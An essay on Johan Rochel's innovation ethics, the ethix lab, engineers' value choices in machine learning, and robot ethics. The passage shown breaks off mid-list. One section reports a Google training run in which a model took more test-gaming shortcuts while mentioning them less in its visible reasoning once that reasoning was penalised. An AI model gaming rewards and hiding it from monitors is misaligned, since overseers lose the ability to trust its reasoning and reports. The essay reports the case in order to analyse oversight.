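# Johan Rochel's innovation ethics and the work of the ethix lab

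## Who Johan Rochel is, and what "innovation ethics" claims

Johan Rochel is a Swiss philosopher and lawyer who works on the ethics and law of new technology. He co-founded ethix, a Zurich organisation that helps companies, public institutions and citizens think through the ethical side of innovation, and he wrote *Les robots parmi nous* (2022), a book in French on the ethics of robots. "Innovation ethics" is his and ethix's term for a team's ethical reflection while it designs, makes and markets a technology. They hold that ethics is part of technical work. They also hold that people should attend to it during that work rather than afterwards, which does not follow from the first claim.

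### Training and career

Rochel comes from the canton of Valais. According to Gull's *A Fairer World*, a 2018 University of Zurich portrait, he left at 20 to study philosophy and political science in Zurich and Lausanne. His University of Zurich staff page, *Johan Rochel*, lists a master's in political philosophy and a law degree, both from Bern. The two accounts are compatible if he took his first degree in one place and his later ones in another. He then earned a doctorate in European and migration law at Fribourg, followed by a habilitation at Zurich, the qualification that entitles a scholar there to teach independently. He is now a private lecturer in Zurich, qualified in international law and legal philosophy.

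Rochel told Gull that he wanted both law and philosophy because lectures by the international lawyer Walter Kälin had persuaded him that law contains a good deal of philosophy, and because he had concluded that a policy lasts only once somebody writes it into a binding text. His habilitation dealt with TRIPS, the agreement that governs intellectual property worldwide. Rochel thinks it gives industrialised countries and businesses too much power, to the detriment of the public. He looked for fairer readings of the existing text instead of proposing to replace it, and Cambridge University Press announced the resulting book for 2026. He takes a somewhat similar approach to engineering, starting from what practitioners already do and asking them to account for it.

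Rochel develops teaching material on the ethics and law of technology at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne. According to EPFL, he won a grant in 2023 for a video series, released in March 2024, and began teaching a course on the ethics and law of artificial intelligence. He also comments in the Swiss media. His page in the directory Avis d'expert‧e‧s, *Johan Robert Rochel*, lists six appearances between January 2020 and November 2025, half of them about robots.

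### The founding of ethix and its status in 2026

The co-founder was Jean-Daniel Strub, who studied theology, took a doctorate in ethics at Zurich and once ran the office of NEK-CNE, the Swiss national ethics commission for human medicine. His NEK-CNE curriculum vitae (*Lebenslauf*, 1 January 2026) dates his role as co-founder and co-managing director from January 2018. *Synergies in innovation*, a proposal for an academic paper from February 2018 (Bourban and Rochel 2018), is consistent with that date. It introduces Rochel as founder of "EthiX: Lab for Innovation Ethics" and describes the lab's business as science communication.

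According to graph.swiss, which republishes data from the commercial register, ethix is legally a non-profit association, although Gull called it a start-up that advises businesses. The association is neutral in party politics and religion, and its purpose is to identify and study ethical challenges of innovation and publish the results of its projects. The earlier of its two register entries dates from September 2020, but it could still have been founded in 2018, because a Swiss association can exist without registering.

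Ethix was still operating in 2026. Its support from the Migros Pioneer Fund has ended (Migros' page *ethix* is labelled "Project completed"), but Strub's CV lists his post there as current. Rochel's position is a little less certain, though his board seat is well supported. A July 2026 copy of the register data names him as one of five board members, with authority to sign jointly, but the latest entry behind it is from June 2023. The evidence that he helps run ethix day to day is older. The Swiss research magazine *Horizons* called him co-director in an undated debate between him and Lenzen, which mentions the robot book.

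### Three views of when ethics should act

In one common view, ethics comes in after engineers finish a product, when a committee, a court or the public decides whether it is acceptable. The advantage is that the judges know what the product does. The drawback is that it already exists and somebody has paid for it.

Another view brings ethics in sooner, as an ingredient added while a project is under way. When someone notices that ethics is missing, the company adopts a set of principles or hires an ethicist. People who hold this view usually assume the technical work was neutral until then.

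Rochel objects to that assumption. He opens his side of the *Horizons* debate by criticizing the statement that ethics must be "integrated" into technological tools, because "ethics are already there". Teams constantly assess options, weigh interests and make strategic choices based on goals and values as they design, manufacture and communicate. He therefore wants to spell out the ethical choices a team has made and is still making.

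If Rochel is right, the engineers hold most of the ethical material, and the ethicist's job is to help them put it into words rather than to supply ethics as an ingredient. Ethix can consistently work this way as an outsider to the companies it advises, as long as it draws out reasons instead of delivering them ready-made.

Rochel's example in the debate is a robot for conflict zones, which must at least respect the law of war. People have to choose its general approach (weighing consequences or following duties), settle rules that others can agree on, and make sure the robot can identify the relevant consequences, evaluate them and act accordingly. The whole task combines value choices with engineering. Rochel asks for behaviour that people can explain and predict, based on rule choices that the makers have documented and can justify. He does not think "true" and "false" are the right categories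 for the outcome.

In *Innovationsethik*, a talk at the technical college in Rapperswil, Rochel (2019) named a contrasting attitude "Technology Hype": technology makes it possible, so we do it. On Rochel's view, someone with this attitude has taken an ethical position without stating it, though they may believe that values played no part. Going from "we can" to "we will" requires a further judgment, for instance that the product is worth having or that a competitor will build it anyway.

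Manuela Lenzen, the science journalist who argued the other side in *Horizons*, objects to the idea that machines could have morals. She argues that algorithms do not understand the world as people do, and that a show of artificial morality might tempt us to use robots in situations they cannot handle. Her argument is compatible with the view that the people who build robots make ethical choices, including where to use them.

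A more serious worry is that the claim that ethics is already there is trivial. Every decision serves some goal, even the choice of a cheaper screw. If serving a goal is enough for a decision to raise an ethical question, the claim doesn't help a team work out where to look. Rochel needs a narrower notion, such as the working definition he wrote with Florian Evéquoz in 2020, under which an ethical question concerns the reasons a person should be able to give for a decision.

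A team can also have values without having good ones. It can state openly that it put speed ahead of its users' privacy, and carry on. Stating the choice makes it easier to criticize, but critics still have to show why it is wrong. Rochel goes further than openness by demanding that choices be justifiable, though in the debate he does not say to whom the team owes the justification or who decides whether it is good enough.

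### The argument for starting early

The case for reflection during the work has three steps:

1. Designing, making and communicating a technology involves choices between values.
2. These choices become harder to undo as the work goes on.
3. So ethical reflection should accompany the work from the start.

Rochel explicitly states the first premise in *Horizons*. The premise about undoing choices does not appear there, in the 2018 proposal or in the 2019 slides, but the conclusion needs it. If a team could reverse any decision without any difficulty or loss, it could build first and examine its values once the product was ready. Rochel's wish for documented choices offers some independent support, since people record their reasons more reliably when they decide than a year later, when they are partly reconstructing them. But this supports keeping good notes from the start more strongly than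 it supports changing course early.

The premise about undoing choices is also half of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are plain, the technology has become part of businesses, habits and infrastructure, and changing it is slow and expensive. Anyone who argues for early ethics on the grounds that late changes are expensive must also deal with how little people know about a technology's effects early on. As a contributor to the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre observed, the less people know about a technology, the more they have to speculate.

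Rochel does not mention Collingridge in the debate, the proposal or the slides, so readers have to work out an answer for him. An example from Bourban and Rochel shows how serious the problem is. A start-up invents a new way to track people's data online and so contributes, knowingly or not, to the general surveillance of citizens. The harm comes from the combined effect of many small innovations. When the founders start writing code, they cannot tell how many other firms will do something similar. By the time anyone can tell, the company's income may well depend on the data.

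Bourban and Rochel reached a similar dilemma through a different argument. They wrote that responsibility may be a good tool for assessing conduct after the fact, but is difficult to use beforehand as a guide to action. They noted that ethicists in several fields rely on substitutes. One is the precautionary principle, which is of little use until someone has specified what counts as harm, which interests deserve special protection, how much uncertainty there is and what precaution would then require. The other is the charge of hubris, that engineers overestimate what they know and can do. Bourban and Rochel call this charge "deeply conservative" because it presses innovators to stay within inherited limits. Neither substitute helps a team much in choosing between two workable designs.

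A better answer is repeated review. Rochel's claim covers manufacture and communication as well as design, so reflection can continue after the first week. A team can reconsider its choices whenever it learns something new, for example after a trial or the first complaints, or before it sells to a new kind of customer. This eases the dilemma but doesn't remove it, because a product becomes harder to change as the team learns more about it. Review helps only if the team can still act on what it finds, say because it released the product in stages or didn't build the whole business on one contested feature. The ethical advice therefore becomes advice about engineering and money, which a small company may not be able to afford to follow.

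The dilemma is about *effects*, so it also does not apply to part of Rochel's programme. Teams already know much of what he wants them to spell out when they make a decision, such as whose interests they weighed, what they were trying to achieve and which option they dropped. Bourban and Rochel add that some ethical questions do not depend on large consequences. New technologies shift the lines people draw between the natural and the artificial, and a single case of cloning would raise that question even if it had no notable impact on society. But the founders of the tracking company could have listed all their aims honestly and still have missed the surveillance.

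Anticipation addresses what a team cannot yet observe. Rochel contributed an explainer called "The Ethics of Anticipation" (2023) to the Science Breakthrough Radar of GESDA, a Geneva foundation that gathers scientists' views of coming research; GESDA's *Johan Rochel* page lists it under his name. GESDA's *The Value of Science Anticipation* describes the foundation's general approach, in which people use an assessment of what might happen to direct what they do now and treat the future as a range of possibilities. For the tracking start-up, this would mean asking what follows if ten firms copy the method, or if a government buys it. The founders would then check whether one design holds up better than another across those cases, without needing to know which case will come true.

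Scholars disagree about how far such exercises can go. The philosopher Seth Lazar, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, defends anticipatory ethics for AI as long as it keeps to what people can already understand reasonably well. Researchers at the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public point to the risks of hubris and public relations in speculative ethics, and have planned interviews with scientists about which concerns are "reasonable" and "timely". There is therefore still a case for accompanying a project with ethical reflection, but it is more modest than the three steps suggest. Starting early preserves options and records the team's reasons at the time, but some things can be learned only once the technology is in use.

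### Innovation ethics and responsible innovation

Anticipation was already central to responsible innovation, a research and policy movement that took shape before ethix existed. In *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten asked innovators to anticipate possible effects, reflect on their own assumptions and commitments, include the public and others with a stake, and respond by changing course. Rochel also focuses on the process of innovation and refuses to wait for a finished product. *Why Ethics of Innovation?*, from the University of Lübeck's Ethical Innovation Hub, likewise rejects retrospective analysis in favour of work on ethical, legal and social aspects from the beginning of a development.

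Bourban and Rochel's 2018 proposal led to an article in *Philosophy and Technology*, *Synergies in Innovation* (2020), which sets out what innovation ethics should add. Its main criticism is that influential frameworks of responsible innovation tend to neglect key ethical issues and much of what responsibility means as a moral idea. A company could anticipate, reflect, include and respond, and still have no basis for deciding which value should prevail when two conflict. *Synergies in Innovation* proposes borrowing arguments from specialised fields where philosophers have already worked on such conflicts. The 2018 proposal lists twelve such fields, including the ethics of big data, geoengineering, drone warfare and doping in sport.

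In these academic texts, "innovation ethics" is a field of applied ethics, which Bourban and Rochel called "emerging" in 2018 when they offered their own definition of it. At ethix, the term describes something a team does in the course of its work. The academic version adds substance to responsible innovation, but it also discusses whether technology is making the whole world artificial, a question fairly remote from the concerns of a product meeting. The ethix version is more relevant to such a meeting. It is also closer to what Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten had proposed, since asking innovators to reflect on their own commitments is similar to asking them to spell out their choices. Rochel differs from them mostly in emphasis. He begins with the particular technical decision and holds that the engineer who makes it is already doing ethics.

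## Why an engineer's technical choices are ethical choices

In *Getting into the engine room*, published online in *AI & Society* in September 2020, Rochel and Evéquoz argue that an engineer's technical choices are ethical choices in one kind of work, setting up a machine-learning system to do a particular task. Florian Evéquoz works at the HES-SO University of Applied Sciences in Sierre. Rochel and Evéquoz use "AI engineer" to mean anyone who selects the data, chooses and configures the algorithms, and tunes the system. Their standard case is an employee who has to meet the objectives of a project leader, who is sometimes an outside client.

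### From decisions to values

Even with a data set and an objective, an engineer still has to decide which records to use, which algorithm to run and when the results are good enough. Each choice involves judging one option better in some respect. Someone can ask why, and the answer will appeal to something the engineer values, such as speed or fairness. Rochel and Evéquoz therefore define ethical questions by the reasons a person should be able to give.

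They are describing what deciding involves, not claiming that engineers actually go through these steps. They think many engineers treat such decisions as purely technical and overlook the evaluation. An engineer who keeps a software package's default settings has still preferred them to the alternatives, perhaps only to save time.

The definition helps to find ethical questions but not to answer them. To say what engineers should do, Rochel and Evéquoz take a standard from the political philosopher Philip Pettit.

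### Non-domination

Pettit understands freedom as non-domination, which means that no one can interfere with you without having to consider your interests. Someone can dominate you without ever interfering. A slave with a kind master may go for years without punishment but is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. Interference can also be compatible with freedom, since Pettit calls it arbitrary only if no mechanism makes the person who interferes take account of the relevant interests of the person affected.

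AI engineers can dominate people in this sense, including people they will never meet or be able to identify. Good intentions don't change this, for the same reason that the master's kindness doesn't. Rochel and Evéquoz propose requiring engineers to justify their choices. An engineer who may have to defend a choice to people who disagree with it needs to anticipate their objections. Many of these will come from people the choice harms, so the engineer has to find out who they are and what they could lose. This makes the requirement a mechanism of the kind Pettit has in mind.

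How well asking engineers to justify their choices works depends on who is asking. An engineer who answers only to a project leader interested in costs can give reasons about costs alone. Rochel and Evéquoz say that engineers owe justifications to their team and to the broader public, and they mention constitutional guarantees and professional codes among the possible safeguards. They don't explain how someone whose application an AI system rejected could ask for a justification.

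They appeal to the values of a liberal democracy, without claiming that Pettit's theory is the best one, and hope that people who hold other theories can accept the same recommendations. This is sensible for professional guidance, though it gives them less to say to a client who rejects those values.

### Blame, accountability and virtue

Rochel and Evéquoz use a classification of responsibility by the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Martin Sand, which is broader than the usual questions of whom to blame and who has to pay. Suppose a spam filter discards a job offer. The engineer is to blame if the cause was a mistake that someone with their expertise should not have made. Accountability applies even if nobody made a mistake. It means the engineer should be able and willing to explain their choices and justify them to others, including how strict they made the filter.

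Responsibility as a virtue is a character trait that combines a readiness to take responsibility with an awareness of what others may reasonably expect. An engineer with this virtue would have considered the risk to people's job offers before anyone lost one.

The paper focuses on accountability and virtue. Accountability concerns choices engineers have already made, but expecting to have to explain their choices can influence what they choose.

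### Choosing and preparing data

Rochel and Evéquoz organise the engineer's work by CRISP-DM, a standard industry description of the stages of a data project: understanding the goal, preparing the data, modelling, evaluation and deployment. Engineers often go back a step when the results are disappointing.

To select suitable data, an engineer has to know both what the client has asked for and why. Existing data sets also contain other people's decisions about categories. For example, most people agree on what counts as a human being in most cases, but not on when human life begins and ends. A machine-learning system needs definite labels, so somebody has to draw the line, and an engineer who uses the data set adopts that line. An engineer who instead feeds the algorithm all the available data still has to justify trusting the algorithm to separate what matters from what doesn't.

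Missing values raise a similar issue. The engineer might fill a gap with the average of the two neighbouring values, leave out the whole category or generate artificial data. Rochel and Evéquoz distinguish between filling gaps so that the algorithm will run and filling them so that the data are balanced. These aims can lead to different data sets. For example, if income is missing mainly for people in irregular work, deleting the incomplete records leaves a complete data set with few such people in it. Merging data sets is also risky because two records with the same name may belong to different people. The engineer has to decide how much checking is enough.

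Some data quality problems are plain errors, such as a misspelled place name. But to call a difference between groups a bias, an engineer needs a standard for which differences are acceptable, and then has to decide whether to correct the data. Rochel and Evéquoz don't think engineers should always correct a bias, but they want engineers to state their standard.

Their example is car insurance. If men and women have different accident records, the difference helps an insurer predict claims. The European Court of Justice nevertheless ruled that insurers may not charge them different premiums on that basis. Rochel and Evéquoz date the decision to 2012, but the court gave its judgment, known as *Test-Achats*, on 1 March 2011. The ruling has applied to new contracts since 21 December 2012, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to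 insurance* (2011).

The guidelines also show that data alone can't determine which price differences are justified. Before the ruling, German law let car insurers use sex in setting premiums and Belgian law did not, so the same statistics could justify a price difference in one country but not in the other. Deleting the column for sex doesn't settle the question, because other factors can correlate with sex. The European Commission allows insurers to use such factors as long as they are risk factors in their own right. If men drive further each year, for instance, an insurer could charge by distance, but its engineers should be able to show that distance predicts accidents independently of sex.

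The paper draws one reason for such limits from the philosopher Sophia Moreau, who argues that people should be able to decide how to live without having to treat certain features of themselves as costs. On this view, a young man considering buying a car should not have to count being male as an added expense.

For this stage, Rochel and Evéquoz recommend that engineers learn the reasons behind the objective, describe their data and categories precisely, and document how they handled missing values. They also recommend that engineers state the standard by which they judged bias and consider what any correction implies.

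### Choosing a model

Engineers often aim for the most efficient algorithm. This goal is less neutral than it sounds, because efficiency always concerns a particular resource, such as time or energy. The algorithm that gives the fastest answer may use more energy than a slower one.

Accuracy can also conflict with explanation. Some complex techniques produce very good results but make any particular result hard to explain. A simpler technique, such as linear regression, can miss the way several variables work together. If a bank chooses the complex model for a small gain in accuracy, it may have nothing useful to tell a rejected applicant. That matters for non-domination because an applicant who doesn't know the reason for a decision can hardly contest it.

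Spam filters show how a measure of performance can hide a value judgment. Rochel and Evéquoz think it better to let some spam through than to block genuine emails. They contrast this with the AUC, a common measure that they say gives both errors the same weight. Strictly speaking, the AUC measures how well a filter ranks spam above genuine email across all possible cut-offs, so somebody still has to choose the cut-off.

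The numbers in the following example are invented. Two filters each process 800 genuine emails and 200 spam emails.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Spam let through | 10 | 30 |
| Genuine emails blocked | 20 | 2 |
| Total errors | 30 | 32 |
| Cost if a blocked genuine email counts five times as much | 10 + (5 × 20) = 110 | 30 + (5 × 2) = 40 |

Filter A is right about 97% of the emails and filter B about 96.8%, so an engineer who goes by accuracy will choose A. With the weighting, B is clearly better, and the exact weight matters little. If a blocked genuine email counts *w* times as much as a missed spam email, A's weighted error total is 10 + 20*w* and B's is 30 + 2*w*, so B is better whenever *w* is above about 1.1. An engineer who picks A for its accuracy has treated the two errors as equally bad, probably without noticing.

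The judgment is harder when users have different interests. Someone waiting to hear from employers has a lot to lose from a blocked email, while someone who is easily fooled by scams may have more to lose from spam. If the filter has a single setting, the engineer decides how to weigh these risks for both of them. The engineer could give users more control by keeping blocked emails in a folder they can search, or by letting them adjust the filter.

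The recommendations for modelling are that engineers should say what they mean by efficiency and how it relates to the objective, list the drawbacks of the tools they choose, and explicitly address conflicts between legitimate aims.

### Evaluating and reporting the results

An engineer can misread results by finding meaning in an accidental correlation, or by overfitting, which means building a model that fits the noise in the data. Rochel and Evéquoz point out that stress, deadlines and unrealistic expectations can distort how an engineer interprets results. If the results aren't good enough, the engineer can change the algorithm, its settings or the data, which raises the earlier questions again.

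The engineer then has to report to the project leader, who may be unable to check the work. Rochel and Evéquoz observe that the engineer can dominate the project leader at this point. For example, if the engineer tested a spam filter only on English emails, a project leader who doesn't know this might install it in an office that works in French. This can happen without the engineer meaning any harm, since there may have been no meeting at which to mention the limitation. The paper therefore recommends making room to discuss shortcomings, as part of a dialogue that continues throughout the project.

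The duty to inform is stronger when a system will make decisions about people automatically than when professionals will use it as a secondary aid. Rochel and Evéquoz conclude that, in general, an engineer's degree of responsibility depends on how much they know about the future use of their work. They also say that engineers should seek an in-depth dialogue with the project leader, so an engineer who avoids finding out about that use in order to limit their responsibility has already failed in a duty.

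### Does the definition cover too much?

The worry about triviality applies to this definition too, since even naming a variable requires a reason. Rochel and Evéquoz reply that engineers don't have to justify every decision, but that every decision should be justifiable in light of the values a company or society accepts.

That makes the demand manageable, but it doesn't tell a team which of its many decisions to discuss. It also weakens the argument from non-domination, which was that engineers should consider other people's interests because they might have to justify their decisions to those people. If nobody asks for a justification, an engineer can make a justifiable decision without having thought about anyone else, and still has unchecked power over the people affected. A company's accepted values may also be part of the problem.

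The approach can use Pettit's idea to distinguish important choices from trivial ones.

A team can start with decisions that affect people who have something at stake but no way to object, such as the weighting in the spam filter, rather than with choices like the name of a variable.

### What the paper takes for granted

Rochel and Evéquoz assume that the client and the objective are legitimate, setting aside cases such as the mafia ordering a data project. They also assume that the data was collected legitimately, and they leave out wider effects on society such as changes in the job market. These limits are reasonable for a paper about configuring systems, but they mean that engineers can't use it to decide whether to build a system at all. For example, an engineer could follow every recommendation and still build an accurate, well-documented tool for tracking dissidents.

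Rainer Mühlhoff (2025) objects more fundamentally to this kind of ethics in *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*. He thinks AI ethics has put too much emphasis on the individual moral agent. Many of the harms that concern him arise from business models and the combined behaviour of large numbers of people, so they may not be visible in any one person's decision. He considers the most relevant questions political, such as whether we want to allow certain companies to build a technology that has certain effects on us all. He argues that researchers who look for biases and measure fairness are mostly doing the industry's work for free.

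Some of Mühlhoff's criticism applies to the engine room paper, in which Rochel and Evéquoz ask engineers to look for bias but don't examine the business they work for. Other parts apply less well. Mühlhoff complains that companies outsource ethics to philosophers and so spare their development teams the work, whereas Rochel and Evéquoz want the engineers to do the thinking. They also recognise that engineers have limited power. Employers can dominate engineers by making them work on projects they cannot endorse, much as a hospital can dominate doctors who themselves have power over patients. Rochel and Evéquoz suggest that professional codes could protect engineers as well as the public.

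Still, their three lists of recommendations cover only what the engineer should do and leave out the employer. An engineer on a tight deadline is expected to organise a discussion of shortcomings with the person who may have set the deadline. A professional code will help if colleagues, a professional body or a court will support an engineer who invokes it, but otherwise the employer can give the job to someone else. Mühlhoff's argument is stronger here, because controlling employers takes regulation. But he also wants individuals to develop the character to question power and take responsibility in their roles, which is close to what Rochel and Evéquoz mean by responsibility as a virtue.

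### A training run at Google

The paper describes engineers who configure a system for a specific task. Today's leading models are general-purpose, and developers shape much of their behaviour by scoring what the models do in training. An incident at Google, which Rochel and Evéquoz do not discuss, helps to test whether their scheme still works for such models.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to check how the model approaches a task. In training, a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer. Developers can penalise such shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which the penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

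Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the model's use of shortcut-related wording fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer calculated with access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

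The recommendations on modelling and evaluation, which ask engineers to state how their measure of success relates to their objective, fit this case well. The objective here was fewer shortcuts, but the model could also lower its penalty by not mentioning them. An engineer who used the model's wording as a benchmark could have reported a large improvement to the project leader while the problem was getting worse. Google also showed accountability in the paper's sense, because it gave an account of what happened, and Dragan and Popa use the case to explain why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

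The definition of an ethical question fits this case less well, because it concerns the reasons for a decision, and nobody decided to penalise the reasoning. One can ask about related decisions, such as how the engineers checked which text the penalty covered, but these questions mainly concern whether the engineers were careful enough, which is again a matter of blame.

The Google engineers also knew less than the engineer in the spam example, who could count each filter's errors before choosing one. The behaviour developed during training, and they had to look for it. They could have had good reasons for penalising shortcuts without knowing what the penalty would do. For models like these, a justification should therefore include how the engineers planned to find out if they were wrong.

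## Three circles of questions, tried on a smart camera and on robots

A team that wants to justify its decisions first has to work out which questions its project raises. Ethix sorts these questions with a three-circle model, which Rochel presented in his 2019 talk in Rapperswil.

The first circle, ethics in the technology, covers the choices a team makes while building. The ethicist is "in the lab", talking to designers, IT specialists, engineers and founders, mostly about data and AI. The second circle, justice in society, covers how the product affects its users and other people. The third covers narratives, the shared stories and habits of thought that shape how people judge a technology. The technology may also change these narratives.

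The circles require different kinds of knowledge, and the third has no obvious experts. An engineer can say how long a camera stores its footage but would have to ask shop assistants whether they feel watched.

### A camera that recognises faces

Rochel's example was Cubera, a start-up with a smart camera whose AI software recorded and processed video. Its founders wanted to explore positive uses of the technology and show that face recognition need not lead to a dystopian society. Rochel asked how they could identify the risks, and how they could deal with them or adapt the way the company worked. He listed six areas of ethical risk in innovation:

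- lack of transparency, or deception
- control over data, and privacy
- potential for misuse
- gaps in responsibility
- contribution to a surveillance society
- negative effects on society

Some entries on the list overlap, since a surveillance society is a negative effect on society. The list also has no entry for narratives, so a team that used only the list could miss the third circle.

For the first circle, the slides mention only "data ethics" and "AI ethics". For a camera, the founders would have to ask whose faces they used to train the software, and how close a match must be before the software reports it. Suppose a shop uses the camera to spot banned customers, and the software wrongly flags one innocent visitor in a thousand. With 5,000 visitors a day, it raises about five false alarms. If the camera also spots one banned customer that day, five of the six people the guards stop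 have done nothing wrong. A stricter setting would cause fewer false alarms but might miss the banned customer.

Rochel's second circle covered the aims of Cubera's customers, the company's contribution to surveillance, and its cooperation with other companies and states (his example was China). A company that sells to other businesses doesn't decide how they use its cameras. It can turn customers away or restrict them by contract, but building limits into the camera may be more reliable. If the camera blurs faces before it saves the footage, a later owner can't search the recordings for a particular person.

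Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) made a change of this kind. It had planned station cameras that would classify passengers by age and gender and collect facial data. After strong public criticism of what the system would do to passengers, SBB kept the cameras in its plans but dropped the face recognition software, as Proctor reports in *SBB u-turns on proposal for widespread facial recognition camera use*. The change was fairly easy because the system was still a proposal. The case supports raising such questions early, though the pressure came from the public and not from reflection inside the project.

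For the third circle, Rochel asked what freedom means in our society, and whether the people in the room would behave differently if someone were filming them. The question about filming partly belongs in the second circle, because a change in behaviour is an effect on society. *Automatisierte Erkennung von Stimme, Sprache und Gesicht*, a Swiss technology assessment by Karaboga, Frei and colleagues (2022), warns that pressure to conform endangers basic rights and democracy. The distinctive concern of the third circle is that people may come to find it normal that a camera can identify them anywhere, and then see nothing to object to.

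Whether they would have lost any freedom depends on what freedom means. If it means that nobody interferes with you, a camera whose footage nobody watches doesn't reduce it. On Pettit's account, which Rochel adopted the following year with Evéquoz, freedom depends on who *could* use the footage and whether they would have to consider the interests of the people in it.

The founders wanted to show that face recognition does not *necessarily* lead to dystopia, which was also a narrative they had a commercial interest in. A single harmless use would be enough to show this. But critics can accept it and still think that dystopia is likely once thousands of companies sell such cameras, including some with less careful founders.

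Cubera seems to have left no public trace outside Rochel's slides, which don't include what the company decided. It may have closed or changed its name, or "Cubera" may be Rochel's pseudonym for a client. The example therefore shows how to use the circles, but it isn't evidence that using them changed a product.

### What the circles bring up about robots

In May 2022, Rochel applied the model to robots in *L'éthique de la robotique*, a factsheet for the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW). The factsheet came out of a pilot project at EPFL led by the roboticist Francesco Mondada. The following month, Rochel published *Les robots parmi nous*, a 160-page guide for people who design or use robots. The book covers robots in industry, care, war and love, and what they reveal about being human.

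The factsheet uses the American roboticist George Bekey's definition of a robot: "a machine, situated in the world, which senses, thinks and acts". A machine is situated in the world if it can exert physical force on it, by moving, gripping or pushing. This excludes purely digital tools such as chatbots, as well as Cubera's camera if it only records and analyses. Rochel also leaves out machines that a person controls entirely from a distance, and automata that only repeat a simple movement.

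The factsheet includes a canvas, a one-page sheet of questions for development teams, politicians and interested citizens. Two of its questions are "Who takes responsibility if there are problems?" and "Does the robot change interactions between humans, for example a team's dynamics?" Rochel recommends going through the circles repeatedly, which is sensible because they overlap. The question about misuse is in the first circle, although whether anyone misuses a robot depends largely on its buyers.

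**Design.** A robot needs a body and usually a voice, and both influence how much people trust it. Rochel asks whether it is desirable to make a robot look like a person or an animal in order to deceive its users. He thinks people need clear information about who or what they are dealing with. Appearance can also reinforce stereotypes. Rochel's example is sex robots, most of which have large breasts, narrow hips and a childlike face. Designers could instead make robots without a recognisable gender.

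Clear information may not be enough. In an interview with the Argentine newspaper Perfil, *Catrin Misselhorn* (2026), the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn describes our empathy with robots as an illusion, not a deception. If she is right, a patient could know that a robot pet feels nothing and still be unable to help caring about it. The patient would learn nothing new from a label saying "this is a machine", and the manufacturer would still have to justify using the patient's feelings, say to sell a subscription.

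**Jobs and teams.** Robots free people from dangerous and repetitive work but also threaten jobs. According to the factsheet, the most exposed sectors have predictable, repetitive processes and little human contact, and robots (unlike AI) mainly threaten the least qualified industrial workers. Work may also change for those who stay. Rochel says that because a robot can't improvise, an employer has to organise the surroundings to suit it, which also makes the staff's behaviour more uniform.

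He recommends lifelong training and a social policy that cushions people in fast-changing industries. He wants governments to treat technological change as permanent, instead of stepping in only once the damage has begun. The canvas, however, has no question about whether anyone will lose their job. Its question about adequate consultation and training covers only the people who will work with the robot.

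A result from November 2026 shows how far robots have come since the factsheet. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced a Google DeepMind model that controls robots, along with a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in containers in the order the line needed, succeeding 96% of the time. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), one model kept track of the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

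Picking loose parts out of a bin takes some adaptation, so the claim that robots can't improvise is weaker than it was in 2022. But the employer still fixed the order and supplied the containers. The robot's usefulness is also hard to judge because, as 凤凰网 notes, Google did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the speed of the line. What counts as a success is unclear too. If the 96% refers to single brackets and errors are independent, the robot would fill a container of 20 without a mistake only about 44% of the time (0.96 to the power of 20). If it refers to whole containers, the robot is much closer to replacing a worker.

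Homes are harder for robots to work in than production lines. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, which covered the previous version of the model, described robots as still far from being able to tidy a room as easily and as well as a person.

Rochel also wants a public discussion about which areas of life should be kept free of robots because people there need contact with another human. The factsheet doesn't settle which areas these are, though it lists care, education and security as fields to examine separately.

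There are two ways to argue for such limits. One is that robots are unable to provide what human contact does, as in the title "Robots cannot replace human contact", under which Avis d'expert‧e‧s lists a July 2022 interview with Rochel. This argument gets weaker as robots improve. The other is that people are entitled to human contact in some situations, for instance when they are dying, however good robots become. The factsheet describes human contact as something we must preserve, which fits the second argument better. Even so, a ban on robots helps a lonely patient only if somebody then pays for a human visitor.

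The factsheet's main narrative is about how robots and humans relate. In science fiction they often compete, until the robots threaten to take control. In the alternative story they cooperate, and the robot is a sophisticated tool that serves humans. Rochel links this narrative to two others. One is about what makes humans special, a question that chess and Go seemed to help answer until machines won at both. The other is about the meaning of life in a society where our grandchildren might work four hours a week.

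He points out that some people have an economic or political interest in presenting reality in a particular way. This applies to the cooperative story too. A manufacturer can truthfully call its robot a tool in the service of humans even if it serves shareholders by replacing warehouse staff. Asking *which* humans a robot serves would bring the discussion back to the second circle.

The canvas asks whether a robot's makers present it as almost human or as a tool. Some recent software fits neither description. Carré (2026), in *Peut‑on être cruel envers une machine ?*, discusses a rule by the AI company Anthropic, in force since 12 November 2026, against prolonged and gratuitous cruelty to its assistant Claude. Claude can end such a conversation. When Anthropic introduced this ability in 2025, it said it was very uncertain about the model's moral status and called the feature a precaution.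 Claude is not a robot by Bekey's definition, but companies could make similar rules for machines with bodies, and the canvas would then need to allow "we don't know" as an answer.

### Who answers for a robot

Engineers and ethicists use the word "autonomous" differently. Rochel quotes the ISO standards for robotics, which define autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks, based on the current state and sensing, without human intervention. A robot that is autonomous in this sense chooses the means to a goal that somebody else has fixed. Ethicists also require the ability to set goals and revise them. Rochel uses this difference to argue that a human must always be responsible:

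1. Only an agent that can set and revise its own goals can be responsible for what it does.
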